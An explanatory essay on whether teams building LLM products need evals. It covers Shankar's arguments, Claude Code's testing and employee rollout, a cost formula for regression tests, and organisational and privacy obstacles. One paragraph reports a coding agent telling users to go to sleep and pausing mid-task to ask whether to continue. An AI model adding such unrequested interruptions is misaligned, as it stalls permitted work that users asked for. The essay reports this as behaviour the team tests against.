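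Shreya Shankar answered the sceptics at greater length in *In Defense of AI Evals, for Everyone*. She uses "evals" to mean any systematic measurement of quality, and argues that products that seem to do without them still benefit from tests others have run. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI test their models heavily on programming, so a coding product starts with a model already tested on much of the work it will do. The shop can rely much less on tests run by others.

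Her argument about borrowed tests is strong, but the broad definition weakens the claim that every team needs evals. If monitoring usage and trying the product at work count, nearly every team already has evals. The sceptics were questioning the need for something narrower, a maintained set of test cases with graders, and a product can do well for a while without one.

Anthropic says that Claude Code's developers began with quick changes based on feedback from employees and users. They added evals later, first for narrow matters such as concision and file edits. Anthropic argues that working without evals starts to fail once an agent has many users, because when people complain that the agent feels worse, the team can only guess why.

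By July 2026 the Claude Code team had a large collection of evals, which Cat Wu, who works on the product, described to Willison (2026) in a public interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. The team mainly tests whether Claude completes programming tasks correctly, and is adding tests for behaviour that annoys users, such as telling them to go to sleep or stopping after two of five steps to ask whether it should continue. Even so, Wu said the team lacks "complete confidence" that a change to the prompt improves the output.

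New features also go to Anthropic's employees first, and reach customers only if enough employees use them and keep using them. This works better for Claude Code than it would for most products, because its developers write software all day and quickly notice when the tool gets worse, whereas the shop's developers rarely have a reason to return a blender. Employ
ee use isn't a complete safeguard either, since it didn't stop the caching bug in spring 2026.

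Other participants in the argument disagreed less than their slogans suggest. Latent Space's *The Great Evals Debate* (2025) contrasted vibes with rigorous evals for coding agents, but treated both as feedback loops that differ in effort and efficiency. In *evals are a scam and we're being gaslit*, the blogger hacktrace accuses vendors of selling complexity and dismisses ready-made scores such as "answer relevancy". But hacktrace also tells teams to find the most important metrics for their own product, as Husain and Shankar do.

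### When the costs outweigh the benefits

In Willison's *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, Husain says error analysis and evaluation take 60–80% of development time on his projects. He compares this work to debugging, and a team without evals would still have to investigate failures, so not all of it is extra work. But somebody has to build and maintain the tests. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that recreating a realistic environment for a coding agent takes a huge amount of work that the final score doesn't show. Another said that running the full tests on every code change would be prohibitively expensive.

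A rough calculation shows when a regression test pays for itself. Let F be the hours it takes to build, r the hours needed to run it and read the results after each change, q the share of changes that do harm, d the share of harmful changes that the test catches, and L the hours lost when a harmful change reaches customers. Over N changes, the test saves time if

N × (q × d × L − r) > F

Suppose the shop's test takes 60 hours to build and one hour per change. One change in ten does harm, the test catches half of those, and each one that reaches customers takes 40 hours of repairs and apologies. The test then saves a net average of one hour per change, so it saves time overall only after 60 changes. If a harmful change takes 200 hours to deal with, the test saves nine hours per change and saves time overall after seven.

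One participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study said that evaluation should be "proportional to what is at stake". A prototype that the team will change ten times and then throw away may not need a formal test set, while an assistant that issues refunds probably does. A calculation in hours leaves out what the team learns by writing the test, and it is a poor measure of harm to a customer with a burn.

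Lyu and colleagues found that some teams ran a representative sample of cases instead of a full test set, and some tested in stages so that only promising changes reached the expensive tests. In Pan and colleagues' case studies, every team that used an LLM judge also used human review. Typically, the judge scored each reply and passed doubtful ones to an expert, who also checked a sample of the rest (5% in one example).

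The harder obstacles are often organisational. Thirteen of van der Maden and colleagues' participants described meetings to agree on what the team was evaluating. In one, the designers and product managers meant the user's experience, while the AI engineers meant something else. The team settled on groundedness partly because it was the idea people were "rejecting the least". Ten participants had to argue for time and money for evaluation, and only six described keeping records that others could reuse. Results that arrive just before a launch are easy to ignore. One participant had watched colleagues decide to release anyway and deal with the problems later.

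Privacy rules can also rule out the easiest method, which is reading customers' conversations. Some of Microsoft's developers were not allowed to read any, so they looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as how often the model apologised. The shop would have the same problem if its privacy policy kept developers from opening chats. It could ask some customers for permission or recruit testers, but neither group would be a random sample of its users.

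### Do products with evals turn out better?

None of these studies compares how products fare with and without eval-driven development. Van der Maden and colleagues suggest comparative research as future work. Pan and colleagues' main results cover only agents that reached users, so they can't show whether teams without test sets fail more often. Their 15 teams show that a company can release an agent without a test set, at least when people check the agent's work.

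LangChain's figures can't settle the question either. Organisations with agents in use were more likely to run evals than respondents as a whole. This could be because evals help products reach customers, because having customers gives a team more reason to test, or because larger companies have more money for both agents and evals.

A large company could run a fairer comparison on its own teams. If 40 teams wanted help with evals but the company had only enough specialists to train 20 at a time, it could choose the first 20 at random and train the rest six months later. In the meantime, it could compare the two groups on complaints, serious failures and the time each team takes to release a change. An independent group would have to grade a sample of replies from every team's product, because teams that learn to look for failures will report more of them even if their products are getting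 better.
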